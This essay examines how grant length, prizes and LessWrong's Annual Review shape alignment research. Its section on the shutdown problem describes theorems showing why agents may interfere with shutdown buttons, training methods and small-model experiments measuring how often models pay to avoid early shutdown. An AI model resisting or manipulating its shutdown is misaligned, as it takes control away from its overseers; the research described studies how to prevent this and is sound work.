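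HHMI scientists also moved further from their old subjects. Librarians label biomedical papers with standard keywords, and Azoulay and colleagues checked how many of a scientist's keywords from 1998 to 2006 had already appeared in their papers from 1986 to 1994. The raw averages were 8.5% for HHMI scientists and 10.4% for the prize winners, and the researchers estimated that the HHMI appointment reduced the overlap by about 10%. HHMI scientists also worked on newer topics. On this evidence, a funder who lengthens grants to encourage researchers to continue earlier work might get more exploration instead.

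The NIH's project grants appear to have kept biologists on their existing lines of work, as critics of alignment research would like to see in that field. NIH reviewers often insisted on preliminary results, and biologists complained that this pushed them towards low-risk extensions of their earlier work. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his past research and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the money on the third project anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the results in 2007.

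### How far this carries over to alignment

The two accounts of short grants are compatible. In both, a researcher who must soon ask for more money will lean towards whatever the reviewer rewards. NIH reviewers rewarded continuity. If alignment funders reward new frames, frequent renewal would instead push researchers to change direction, and a longer grant would let them continue a line of work. But a long grant mostly gives researchers more room to follow their own preferences. Soares thinks most alignment researchers want to follow their own intuitions. If so, a long grant would probably fund more years of work on the recipient's own framework and little on anyone else's.

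Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for ordinary grant applicants. HHMI investigators had large budgets, laboratories of 10 to 25 people, expert feedback and university posts, and were already among the best in their fields. They also could not separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of the money, freedom or feedback, or rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to branch out.

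The keyword measure may exaggerate how far people moved. Wentworth followed one idea from simulated physical systems to information theory, but a librarian might well have labelled his papers as separate subjects. Some of the eight HHMI scientists the economists interviewed similarly said that their old projects had led logically to new ones, which the appointment made easier to pursue. Others had waited until their first renewal to try anything different. The gap in output between HHMI scientists and the prize winners appeared only after four or five years, so a funder who tried Carey's two-year version might see no effect by the end.

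Myers and Tham surveyed 4,175 American professors to try to isolate the effect of grant length. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant, with a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a random duration between two and ten years. Each professor picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but not untenured ones. Most independent alignment researchers resemble the untenured professors because they have no job security. Larger grants also tilted professors towards expanding their ongoing projects, while smaller grants tilted them towards new directions. A three-year stipend is larger than a one-year stipend, so this result slightly favours the idea that Carey's grants would encourage continuation. But expanding a project often means hiring people, which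 matters less to somebody working alone.

All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about the range funders might realistically consider, moved the share of professors choosing any given strategy by one or two percentage points. Going from one year to three is a much bigger change, but the survey did not include one-year grants. Neither size nor length made professors more likely to work on the accuracy or reliability of their results, the listed option closest to testing an existing idea.

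The professors also valued longer grants much less than Carey's argument would suggest. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last another year. But 59% of them already had tenure, and many of the rest had a salary regardless of the grant. An independent researcher whose rent depends on the next funding decision would presumably give up more. The survey's choices were also hypothetical, and only 3% of the invited professors completed it.

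There is still a good case that Carey's proposal would keep experienced people in the field, but little evidence that it would lead them to test and extend each other's ideas. A funder could make this more likely by specifying the line of work in a long grant, but the grant would then start to resemble an NIH project grant, and the recipient would lose the freedom that seems to have made the HHMI appointments productive.

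## Do prizes for building on named earlier work attract useful entries?

A funder who wants people to continue a particular line of work can offer a prize, let anyone enter, and pay only for results it likes. Since 2022, alignment organisations have run several prizes that reward only entries advancing a specified earlier work or problem. One drew a single entry and another drew 197.

### The open prize of 2017 and 2018

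The field's first regular prize, the AI Alignment Prize, accepted entries on any alignment topic and did not name any earlier work to build on. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two LessWrong contributors, launched it in November 2017 with money from Paul Christiano. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported more than 40 entries in the first round. They tripled the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 and split it among six winners.

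Interest then fell. Twelve people entered the third round in 2018, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that its two and a half months had been too short. They kept the fourth round open for more than five months but received ten entries. They paid $20,000 to four winners and closed the prize with a last *Announcement* in early 2019.

One organiser attributed the decline to novelty wearing off, and thought people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous. Some readers were discouraged because the winners' entries looked far more polished than anything they could produce. Others thought the winners would have done the work anyway. Another reader thought the organisers had given up too early, because strong researchers won't plan six months of work around a prize until they trust that it will still be there.

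Two of the first prizes went to new frameworks. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won $7,500 for Embedded Agency, and Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for an essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove mathematical guarantees about how agents learn. Kosoy said in the comments that the essay would probably have come much later, or not at all, without the prize, because of a reluctance to publish anything without non-trivial theorems.

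The open prize also paid for some extensions. Ryan Carey won $2,500 for work on three problems with an earlier proposal for keeping AI systems correctable. Alexander Turner won the same amount for two posts on limiting an agent's side effects. He wrote one of them after Demski pointed out the worst flaw in the other.

### One entry for $50,000

In September 2022 Kosoy announced a much larger prize on behalf of ALTER, an Israeli organisation. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, and entrants had just over a year to submit work.

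Entrants could choose from eight topics. Several involved infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when none of the hypotheses it can consider describes the world completely. Another was learning in environments with traps, where an agent can't undo its mistakes. An entry had to include a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with an array of natural properties. Kosoy gave four examples of earlier results that would have qualified, all theorems or definitions.

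Kosoy would pick three finalists, and a panel of judges would score each one. Each judge could give up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16. If nobody reached 12, ALTER would not award the prize.

ALTER would also consider the winners for research jobs, and Kosoy described this as the main reason for the contest. Kosoy promised no mentoring, partly because the contest was meant to find people who could work with little guidance. Entrants could still ask technical questions, and Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals.

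ALTER received one entry and decided it did not merit the prize. A reader who welcomed the contest had written that they were far from good enough to contribute anything meaningful. An open prize of $7,500 had helped bring Kosoy's agenda into print, but ALTER's offer, more than six times as large, produced no result that advanced it.

### A contest on two named problems

The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, named two problems that were not part of one person's research programme. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. The second was corrigibility, particularly how to design an AI system that lets people shut it down.

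The contest drew 118 entries. It paid seven final prizes worth $61,000 in total, and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

| Winner | Prize | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Theorems on why shutdown is hard, and a proposed way to train agents that allow it |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two sensible conditions on shutdown conflict |
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical account of how a system latches onto a cause of the intended goal |
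| Ethan Perez and colleagues | $6,000 | Using language models to write tests of language models' behaviour |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Giving an agent reasons to expect that it will benefit from shutting down |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Simplified explanations of an agent that researchers can check exhaustively |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting people's preferences from how their values depend on one another |

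The judges acknowledged the limits of some of these entries. John Wentworth thought Ruthenis showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem but did not find the proposal particularly promising. De Font-Reaulx conceded that the entry needed more integration with the existing alignment literature. A reader then pointed to two earlier papers by Yoav Shoham on much the same idea. An entrant could therefore win a prize on a named problem without finding out what others had already written about it.

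Perez and colleagues had also finished their paper before the awards, since Thornley's later work cites it as a 2022 paper. Their prize therefore rewarded good work that it can't have caused. Perez advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three authors.

### What Thornley proved

Nate Soares and three co-authors had posed the shutdown problem in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, states it as the problem of designing an agent that:

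- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In their 2015 theorems, Soares and colleagues showed that expected-utility maximisers often have an incentive to interfere with the button. These agents behave as if they gave every outcome a numerical score and took the action with the highest average score. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and also specify when an agent will act on the incentive. The contest entry had two theorems, and the published paper has three.

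The First Theorem connects what an agent prefers with what it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent can interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will reliably choose 10% if it prefers to stay on and 90% if it prefers to shut down. One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not about the act itself.

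The Second Theorem is about how often an agent will have a preference either way. An agent might be exactly indifferent between a short run in which it earns its user $100 and a long run in which it earns $150. If either run earned one dollar more, the agent would no longer be indifferent. A useful agent has to notice such small differences, so it will usually prefer one run to the other. Thornley later compared the ideal case to a knife edge that designers will rarely hit.

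Under the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger one.

Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley considered each condition and chose completeness as the one to break. If an agent has complete preferences and doesn't prefer either of two options, a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it, as in the example of the extra dollar.

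People often have no preference between two options, even after one of them is slightly improved. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives an example. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley wants agents to treat runs of different lengths the same way. An agent would try to do well within a run of any given length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either was.

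Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference chooses at random. To train such an agent, you put it in the same situation many times and give it less reward for repeating a run length. You also keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to pick a length at random and perform as well as it can within that length.

### The papers that followed

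Thornley's contest entry ended with a promise to keep investigating, and the work has continued. Thornley soon wrote a shorter explanation of the proposal for people who found the entry too long. Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences will follow plans even when another available plan would turn out better whatever happens. A fellow in the summer 2023 cohort of the MATS training programme answered with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, after discussing drafts with Thornley and Wentworth. Thornley published the original theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024), in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

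Thornley, Roman and colleagues ran the first experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively within each length. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2025.

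In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural-network agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the language models on multiple-choice questions about when to shut down, then tested them on a different kind of question. In one example, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and has a 60% chance of being shut down early. The draft would score 4 if the shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, for an average of 6. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but doing so lowers either score by a point. The average would rise to 6.5, so a model that maximized its average score would make the change. A neutral model would not, because its draft would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

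Training lowered Qwen's average probability of paying from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. These are early results from small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so they are weak evidence of how a capable agent would treat a real off switch. But Cullen and colleagues had trained the models only on simpler questions that involved no probabilities, and the behaviour carried over.

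Snyder's prize-winning result helps to show what this neutrality costs. It concerns two conditions that both sound sensible. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average score. Under "weak indifference", if one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, even if the two differ in how likely they make shutdown. Snyder proved that an agent can't always satisfy both. The proof uses a choice among four actions, and numbers like these are enough to cause trouble:

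| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 90% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Sane pure bets makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and weak indifference makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences are circular. Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to help researchers analyse proposals by identifying which condition each one gives up. Thornley's neutral agents satisfy something very close to weak indifference, so unless their preferences are circular, they must sometimes pass up a better pure bet.

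Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticised the same drawback with a different argument. In one example, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even if the longer run is worth a thousand times as much. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but reply that an agent trained to maximise it would prefer longer runs and might then resist shutdown.

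Thorstad, a philosopher, also doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be hard in the cases people fear most. A dog may want to eat something horrible it finds on a walk, but drop it when its owner says so. Thornley's agent is like the dog before the owner speaks. If people ask an agent to shut down, it learns that something may be badly wrong, and if it cares at all about what people want, it now has a reason to comply. Thornley's argument therefore works only if agents care very little about human wishes. Thornley presents the proposed training method as a third line of defence, for use when attempts to make an agent share our goals or dislike resisting shutdown have failed. Thorstad's objection is stronger against using the theorems to predict disaster than against keeping the method as insurance.

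By October 2026 the work had reached researchers who test current AI systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on turning records of AI agents' behaviour into tests of whether they resist shutdown, cites three papers by Thornley. A citation is weak evidence of influence, though, and Thornley wrote or co-wrote most of the sequels.

Thornley's extension is the best outcome on record from an alignment prize for building on named work, and $16,000 is a small price for it. It has grown into something like a framework, with its own name ("constructive decision theory"), training method and critics. It's less clear how much of this the prize caused, since Thornley might have taken up the problem without it. There is no public account of what the other six winning ideas led to.

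### Paying for partial answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, ran the largest of these contests in early 2022. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, an AI system might predict what a security camera will show. If a burglar puts a photograph in front of the lens, the system may contain the information that the valuables are gone even though the picture still looks normal. ARC wanted a way to train such a system to honestly answer straightforward questions about what happened.

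In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

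More than a quarter of the proposals therefore earned something. ARC planned to publish summaries of the proposals with counterexamples, which are situations where a proposed method would fail. An entry could win even if ARC had found a counterexample to it, a much lower standard than ALTER's. That standard suits a problem nobody knows how to solve, because a failed method and the reason it fails can both help the next person.

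The ELK contest's entry numbers and payments are public, but its results are unknown because it is hard to tell whether anyone used the entries. The next big publication on the subject from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, an open problem that ARC called central to its approach to ELK. Nobody seems to have published an account of which proposals, if any, influenced that paper or work elsewhere. De Sousa's winning entry in the later AI Alignment Awards did borrow the idea of approximate proofs from ARC's own research.

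### Small bounties on single conjectures

Wentworth and Lorell tried a much narrower design in spring 2025. They offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, a conjecture from their work on natural abstractions. Two weeks later they offered another $500 for a related conjecture about whether two variables always have one summary that covers all the information they redundantly share. Lorell settled the first conjecture in 2026.

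The terms set out the mathematics precisely but allowed approximate answers. An error two or three times that of the original variable would certainly be acceptable. For the second problem, the people offering the bounty were willing to divide it among those who posted important intermediate steps, or to pay part of it for a counterexample.

Readers suggested approaches and difficult test cases and corrected one another's calculations, but nobody claimed either bounty. Wentworth and Lorell closed the first one when they published their own proof, which later failed.

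Harwood and Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the bounty, mostly to practice this kind of proof, but Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before the two started. They worked through it to see if they could improve its constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and they spent several more days making sure. Lorell then helped them strengthen their counterexamples until these showed that the step could introduce unlimited error.

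The mistake mattered because Wentworth and Lorell had expected the theorem to underpin nearly all their later work on natural latents, and they were about to abandon the stochastic version and rewrite a paper. The bounty paid nobody, but it drew two capable people to the problem, and they checked the proof more carefully than most readers check a forum post.

Harwood and Gillen kept trying to prove the conjecture themselves, part time, and wrote up their failed attempts. In their numerical searches, the error of the best deterministic variable was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one, so they concluded the conjecture was probably true. In January 2026 they guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two. Lorell's computer-checked proof appeared seven months later.

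The $500 can't have paid for much of this work. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, supported Harwood's share. The bounty contributed a question that other people could understand and attempt without first accepting the whole natural abstractions agenda. The second conjecture has no announced winner, although one reader soon sketched a possible counterexample to the original wording.

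### Why the responses differed

| Prize | What an entry had to do | Entries | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER | Prove a hard theorem or find a fruitful definition within one agenda | 1 | $0 of $50,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | Make progress on one of two problems | 118 | $66,000 |
| ELK prize | Propose a training method, even a flawed one | 197 | $274,000 |
| Natural latents bounties | Prove an exact conjecture | No successful claims | $0 of $1,000 |
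| Open prize, first and last rounds | Contribute anything useful to alignment | Over 40, then 10 | $15,000, then $20,000 |

Much of the difference is probably due to the background an entrant needs. Decision theorists can understand the shutdown problem from its three conditions, and they already know how to prove theorems about preferences. Thornley, then at Oxford's philosophy faculty, argued that philosophers and decision theorists were well placed to help solve it. A decision theorist entering ALTER's contest would first have had to learn infra-Bayesianism, mostly from long technical posts, and then find something its inventors had missed.

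Few people could do that, and some of the best qualified couldn't enter. ALTER's rules excluded its directors, its judges and anyone it employed or supported. If an agenda has only a handful of experts and the organiser already pays some of them, a prize has to create new experts before it can reward them. More mentoring might have helped. In the 2019 discussion of the open prize, a commenter who was apparently Kosoy offered about four hours a week to newcomers interested in the learning-theoretic agenda, and other readers thought a shortage of mentors was holding the field back.

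Paying only for success makes a difficult subject even less attractive. Wentworth's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid $35,000 for six months. Someone who gave up that income to spend six months on ALTER's prize would need a 70% chance of winning to break even. No outsider could reasonably expect those odds from a panel that wanted 12 points out of 16. An entrant to ARC's contest could write up an idea much more quickly and had better than a one in four chance of getting at least $1,000.

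The natural latents problem was the most precise question of the five, which made mistakes easier to find but didn't make the problem easier to solve. Looser questions attract more entries and leave more to the judges' taste. The AI Alignment Awards fell somewhere in between, and both entries that Soares judged contained proofs that others could check.

The time allowed doesn't seem to explain much. ALTER gave entrants more than a year, and the open prize's entries kept falling after its organisers doubled the length of a round. But the contests also differed in publicity, prestige and total money, and there are too few of them to measure the effect of any one rule. A better test would be to offer the same named problem twice, once with a single large prize and once with small payments for partial results.

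The number of entries is also a poor guide to usefulness. ARC got the most entries, but there is the least evidence of what they led to. The natural latents bounty had no winner, yet it led to the discovery of a serious error.

### What each design displaces

ALTER's prize displaced very little research because hardly anyone did work for it. It did tie up $50,000 for a year, enough to support one researcher for six months at the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of about $100,000 per person-year. Holding money for a prize that nobody wins does little harm if the funder can spend it afterwards, but more if good projects go without funding in the meantime.

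The popular contests draw more work from entrants than the prize money would fund through grants. If each of ARC's 197 proposals took one week, which is only a guess, entrants did nearly four years of work in total, while ARC's $274,000 in grants would have funded less than three. That would be a good deal for the funder, but most entrants were unpaid, and some would otherwise have been developing their own ideas. Others were students or people from other fields who might not have worked on alignment at all.

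A bounty on a single conjecture mainly takes up the time of the few people able to attempt it. Two of those people wrote the conjecture and would have worked on it anyway.

The judges of every named-work prize also have some power over which ideas count. Kosoy chose the topics for a prize on Kosoy's own agenda, and would have chosen the finalists too. Soares judged Thornley's generalisation of theorems that Soares had co-written. Wentworth and Lorell decided what counted as a reasonable error. To guard against financial conflicts, ALTER barred its judges' partners and close relatives, and ARC refused to pay its own board member. But none of the prizes seems to have had a rule about judges assessing challenges to their own ideas.

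Some of this is unavoidable, since the people who understand an agenda best usually believe in it. The judges still rewarded negative results. Soares praised Snyder's impossibility result and said that such results have often shown researchers a way forward. But Thornley and Snyder both accepted that the shutdown problem was hard and important. An entrant who argued, as Thorstad did later, that researchers had overstated the problem would have had little to offer a contest that asked for progress on it. ALTER's rules were stricter. A theorem showing that part of Kosoy's agenda couldn't work might have qualified, but an essay arguing that the whole agenda had the wrong goal would not have, however persuasive.

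Open prizes also depend on their judges' taste, but the judges don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Mowshowitz and Slepnev could not have named the learning-theoretic agenda as a topic in 2018, because Kosoy had not yet written the essay that explained it.

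## Does paying people to review old posts lead to work that extends them?

Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof two months after it went online. After two months, a forum post has usually left the front page, and few people have a reason to go back to it. LessWrong's main remedy is the Annual Review, in which members reread, criticise and rank posts from an earlier year. The organisers pay small prizes for the best posts and reviews.

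### How the Annual Review works

The first Annual Review began in November 2019 and covered posts from 2018. It now runs each winter on posts that are one to two years old. According to LessWrong's guide, it has three stages:

1. For two weeks, members cast preliminary votes. A post with two votes goes on to the next stage.
2. For four weeks, members write public reviews of the remaining posts. A post needs at least one review to go on.
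3. For two weeks, members vote on the posts that are left.

The final vote is quadratic, so the points a vote uses rise much faster than its strength. In the Review of 2022 posts, each voter had 500 points and could rate a post good, important or extremely important, worth 1, 4 and 9. Rating one post extremely important left fewer points for the others. In the two most recent Reviews, the organisers also multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their strong upvote. The 50 highest-ranked posts go on a permanent "Best of LessWrong" page.

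A LessWrong post gets most of its karma in its first days, when readers can tell whether it is interesting but not whether anyone will still use it in a year. The LessWrong team wanted to judge posts again after the excitement had faded and flaws had time to surface. *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, the launch post, described the review as an experiment in improving the site's long-term feedback and rewards. An author who expects a second judgement has some reason to write a careful post that will look better later than it does at first.

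Voters with the most karma have the most influence in the Review, as they do on LessWrong's front page, so the later judgement of a post still comes from much the same established members as the first.

### How many posts get a second look

In the first Review, 59 of 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts, and 39 people wrote 120 reviews, according to Ben Pace's *2018 Review* (2020). Authors wrote 24 of those reviews about their own posts. Later Reviews have been larger.

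| | Posts from 2022 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written that year | 5,330 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 579 | 671 |
| Reviewed and put to the final vote | 168 | 196 |
| Displayed as the best of the year | 50 | 50 |

In the Review of 2024 posts, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

Many posts drop out of the review because there are too few reviewers. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 363 nominated posts had the two votes they needed, but 195 of them dropped out because nobody reviewed them. The remaining 168 posts shared 227 reviews, so most of them probably got only one. These figures cover every subject on LessWrong, not just alignment.

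The prizes have varied from year to year.

| Posts from | Prizes for posts | Prizes for reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 |
| 2020 | About $13,500, including readers' donations | $3,600 |
| 2021 | $100 to $800 for each winning post | $4,425, with about $450 added later |

Raemon, of the LessWrong team, explained the payments in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023). A review that gave some detail about why a post was good or bad earned $50, and a good-faith attempt to evaluate the post earned $100. Raemon offered $300 to $1,000 for very thorough reviews of the top-ranked posts, but at that point nobody had written one. The largest prize was $200.

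Based on the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of research costs, $100 pays for roughly two hours of a researcher's time. One reader told Raemon that $100 was a big deal for a student without a job, but it is unlikely to attract a senior researcher. One reviewer of an interpretability paper reported spending about eight hours on the review. The organisers have sometimes hired reviewers directly instead, paying one person for in-depth reviews of 2020 posts and two people for reviews of 2022 posts.

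The Review takes little time away from new research. At eight hours each, the 227 reviews of 2022 posts would have taken less than one person's working year.

### Does the Review reward extension?

A review can itself be a small extension, because it can test or correct the post. Wentworth had written that the benefits of drugs that kill worn-out cells fade quickly once treatment stops. One reviewer of the 2021 posts cited a study in which a single short course had helped for at least seven months, and Wentworth replied. Another member reviewed their own post about an AI system that learned Atari games from very little play. They had predicted that a better system would appear quickly, and reported that none had after more than a year.

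Reviewers also describe what happened after a post came out. Nobody has published an account of what ARC's ELK contest led to, but a contestant named Akash described some of the results in a review of ARC's original report. Akash wrote that in early 2022, junior researchers in Berkeley held weekend retreats about ELK and discussed their proposals over lunch. A friend of Akash's came to Berkeley to work on ELK, stayed, and later joined Anthropic. Akash also took seriously the argument that the contest had reduced independent thinking. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests that the contest's main effect may have been on people's careers.

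Some authors revise their posts for the Review. Alexander Turner, for example, published a rewrite of a 2019 post on why AI systems might seek power. The Effective Altruism Forum copied LessWrong's format to review its first decade of posts, but it also offered money for revisions. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* set aside up to $5,000 for authors who updated their posts, as much as it offered for the best reviews. This is the closest any of these programmes came to paying directly for extensions, although the money was for authors extending their own work. It's unclear how many took up the offer.

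The larger prizes and the permanent display go to posts that voters remember as valuable, which is closer to rewarding lasting popularity than rewarding work that extends those posts. If somebody tests an old post and it passes, the test may help the old post in the vote, but the tester gets nothing from that. To earn the same rewards, the test has to win its own Review a year or two later, after enough people have read and nominated it.

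The results for 2022 posts include a few cases where the title shows that one post responds to another. Of the 161 posts with a positive score, these finished as follows:

| Original | Place | Response | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" | 1 | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 3 |
| "AGI Ruin" | 1 | "On A List of Lethalities" | 113 |
| "AGI Ruin" | 1 | "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | 116 |
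| "The shard theory of human values" | 49 | "Contra shard theory" | 117 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | 43 | "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1" | 157 |

All five responses finished below the posts they answered, four of them far below. The fifth, by Paul Christiano, finished closer, so voters will reward a direct reply to someone else's argument, at least from such a well-known author. These are only five cases, and the responses may have been less useful than the originals, but there is no sign in them that the Review favours posts that extend earlier work.

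The Review also covers each post only once. Lorell settled the conjecture about natural latents in 2026, five years after Wentworth's first posts about testing natural abstractions and long after the Review of 2021 posts had closed.

Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewed posts attract more follow-up work. One way would be to count how many later posts link to those that finished just inside the top 50 and to those that finished just outside. This would be fairer than comparing winners with all other posts, because a good post will attract both votes and later work. The site already keeps the necessary data, and in December 2023 Raemon published a list of posts ranked by how many other posts link to them.

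### A trial of in-depth reviews

Three researchers, adamShimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, had already tried writing much longer reviews, with unofficial support from the LessWrong team. In February 2021, adamShimi asked which Alignment Forum posts deserved one (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, 2021). The three wanted to learn what peer review for alignment would look like (*Reviews for the Alignment Forum*). They planned to review a range of posts, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and turn the answers into guidelines for an official process.

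Each review summarised the post, identified the assumptions it depended on, and assessed its relevance to the field. Authors were keen, and Wentworth offered several of his posts and asked people to try hard to refute them. He did not want this to become the default kind of feedback, because much of the Forum's work is exploratory, but he wanted authors to be able to request it when they felt ready.

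The first review covered a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting. He described several AI systems that researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power than was available in 2020, and argued that at least one would probably transform the world. The reviewers objected that this mattered only if that much computing power might arrive soon.

In the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo replied that he did not believe it would. He was working with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which assigns probabilities to how much extra computing power transformative AI will need and puts 50% on twelve orders of magnitude or less. Kokotajlo argued that if the examples persuade you to raise that to 80%, some of the extra 30 points should go to much smaller increases, which companies could reach within years.

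Shimi admitted to misreading a sentence in the post but did not accept the conclusion. He argued that if someone shows you how to make a thing for a trillion dollars, you have learned nothing about whether a million would be enough. Another participant gave an example with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3, but its 25% all goes to 2, because the second coin doesn't affect whether you score 1. Likewise, evidence about a huge amount of computing power might barely change the odds for a small amount.

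Kokotajlo accepted that the reasoning was valid but doubted that it applied to his case. After talking to Shimi, he wrote a separate document spelling out the step that the post had left to its readers, so a review that misread the post did lead its author to extend it. Two years later, Kokotajlo was still dismayed that careful readers had missed the main point, though he supported paying them. Raemon agreed that the review had not described the argument fairly, but he valued its close checking of the examples and was considering a prize of $400 to $1,000 for the review.

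The second review, in June 2021, covered a research agenda by Abram Demski, who wanted AI systems to learn human norms even though no feedback from people, including their feedback about feedback, is fully reliable. His main example was language, which children learn without a perfect model to copy. Shimi and colleagues argued that the example was misleading because language has no single correct standard. A journalist and a novelist follow different norms, so a system could become better than people at many kinds of writing without approaching one ideal. They also thought a technical section belonged in a separate post.

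The team seems not to have done a third review, and it did not publish guidelines or a reason for stopping. The work was unpaid and took three people for each post, which may be why it stopped. There is no obvious follow-up to Demski's agenda that started from the review.

### The 2023 dispute

In *Review AI Alignment posts* (January 2023), Habryka suggested using the Annual Review to test a review process for alignment. He wrote that many researchers had told him they wanted one, but he had hesitated to set up anything official because the field had so few shared standards. Members had just nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and Habryka thought the top ten deserved serious criticism because people might base new research on them.

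Habryka had named Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, as one of the people who wanted more review. Shah replied that his view was mixed. He agreed that much alignment writing was confused or made claims without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to. He also predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, instead of checking the details, as readers needed.

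One commenter proposed a two-part form covering the importance of the work and its details. Shah answered that academic reviewers already focus on the details, and that people on the two forums were not good at this, partly because many did not know enough machine learning to judge technical papers.

An organiser thought this attitude was self-defeating. The organiser argued that Shah and others who complained about weak posts presumably thought they could reason better than the people who wrote them, so they could review the few lines of work they found promising without waiting for everyone else to join in. Shah replied that he already reviewed papers privately for their authors. He said a public review would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write it for readers with very different backgrounds and hold it to a higher standard.

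Another commenter found the weak point in Shah's first argument by noting that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah conceded this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many mistakes.

The evidence since then is mixed. Harwood and Gillen were less familiar with natural latents than Wentworth and Lorell, but they found an error that both authors had missed. However, they were checking a proof, which fails if any step is invalid. Shimi's team assessed an informal argument and got its main point wrong. Shah's doubts therefore seem stronger for conceptual posts, which make up most of the Alignment Forum.

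Shah's prediction about old disagreements had some basis in earlier debates. After the first Annual Review, a researcher objected to Alignment Forum members ranking work from outside their own school, because neither of the field's two main schools understood why the other's work was useful. The researcher argued that their ratings of each other would be uninformative, but that newcomers would mistake them for expert consensus. The researcher would have supported a review by a body that represented everyone, but thought it would be hard to assemble. Shah estimated that he had spent about six months in total debating such disagreements, and he thought the main obstacle was finding an approach that made progress.

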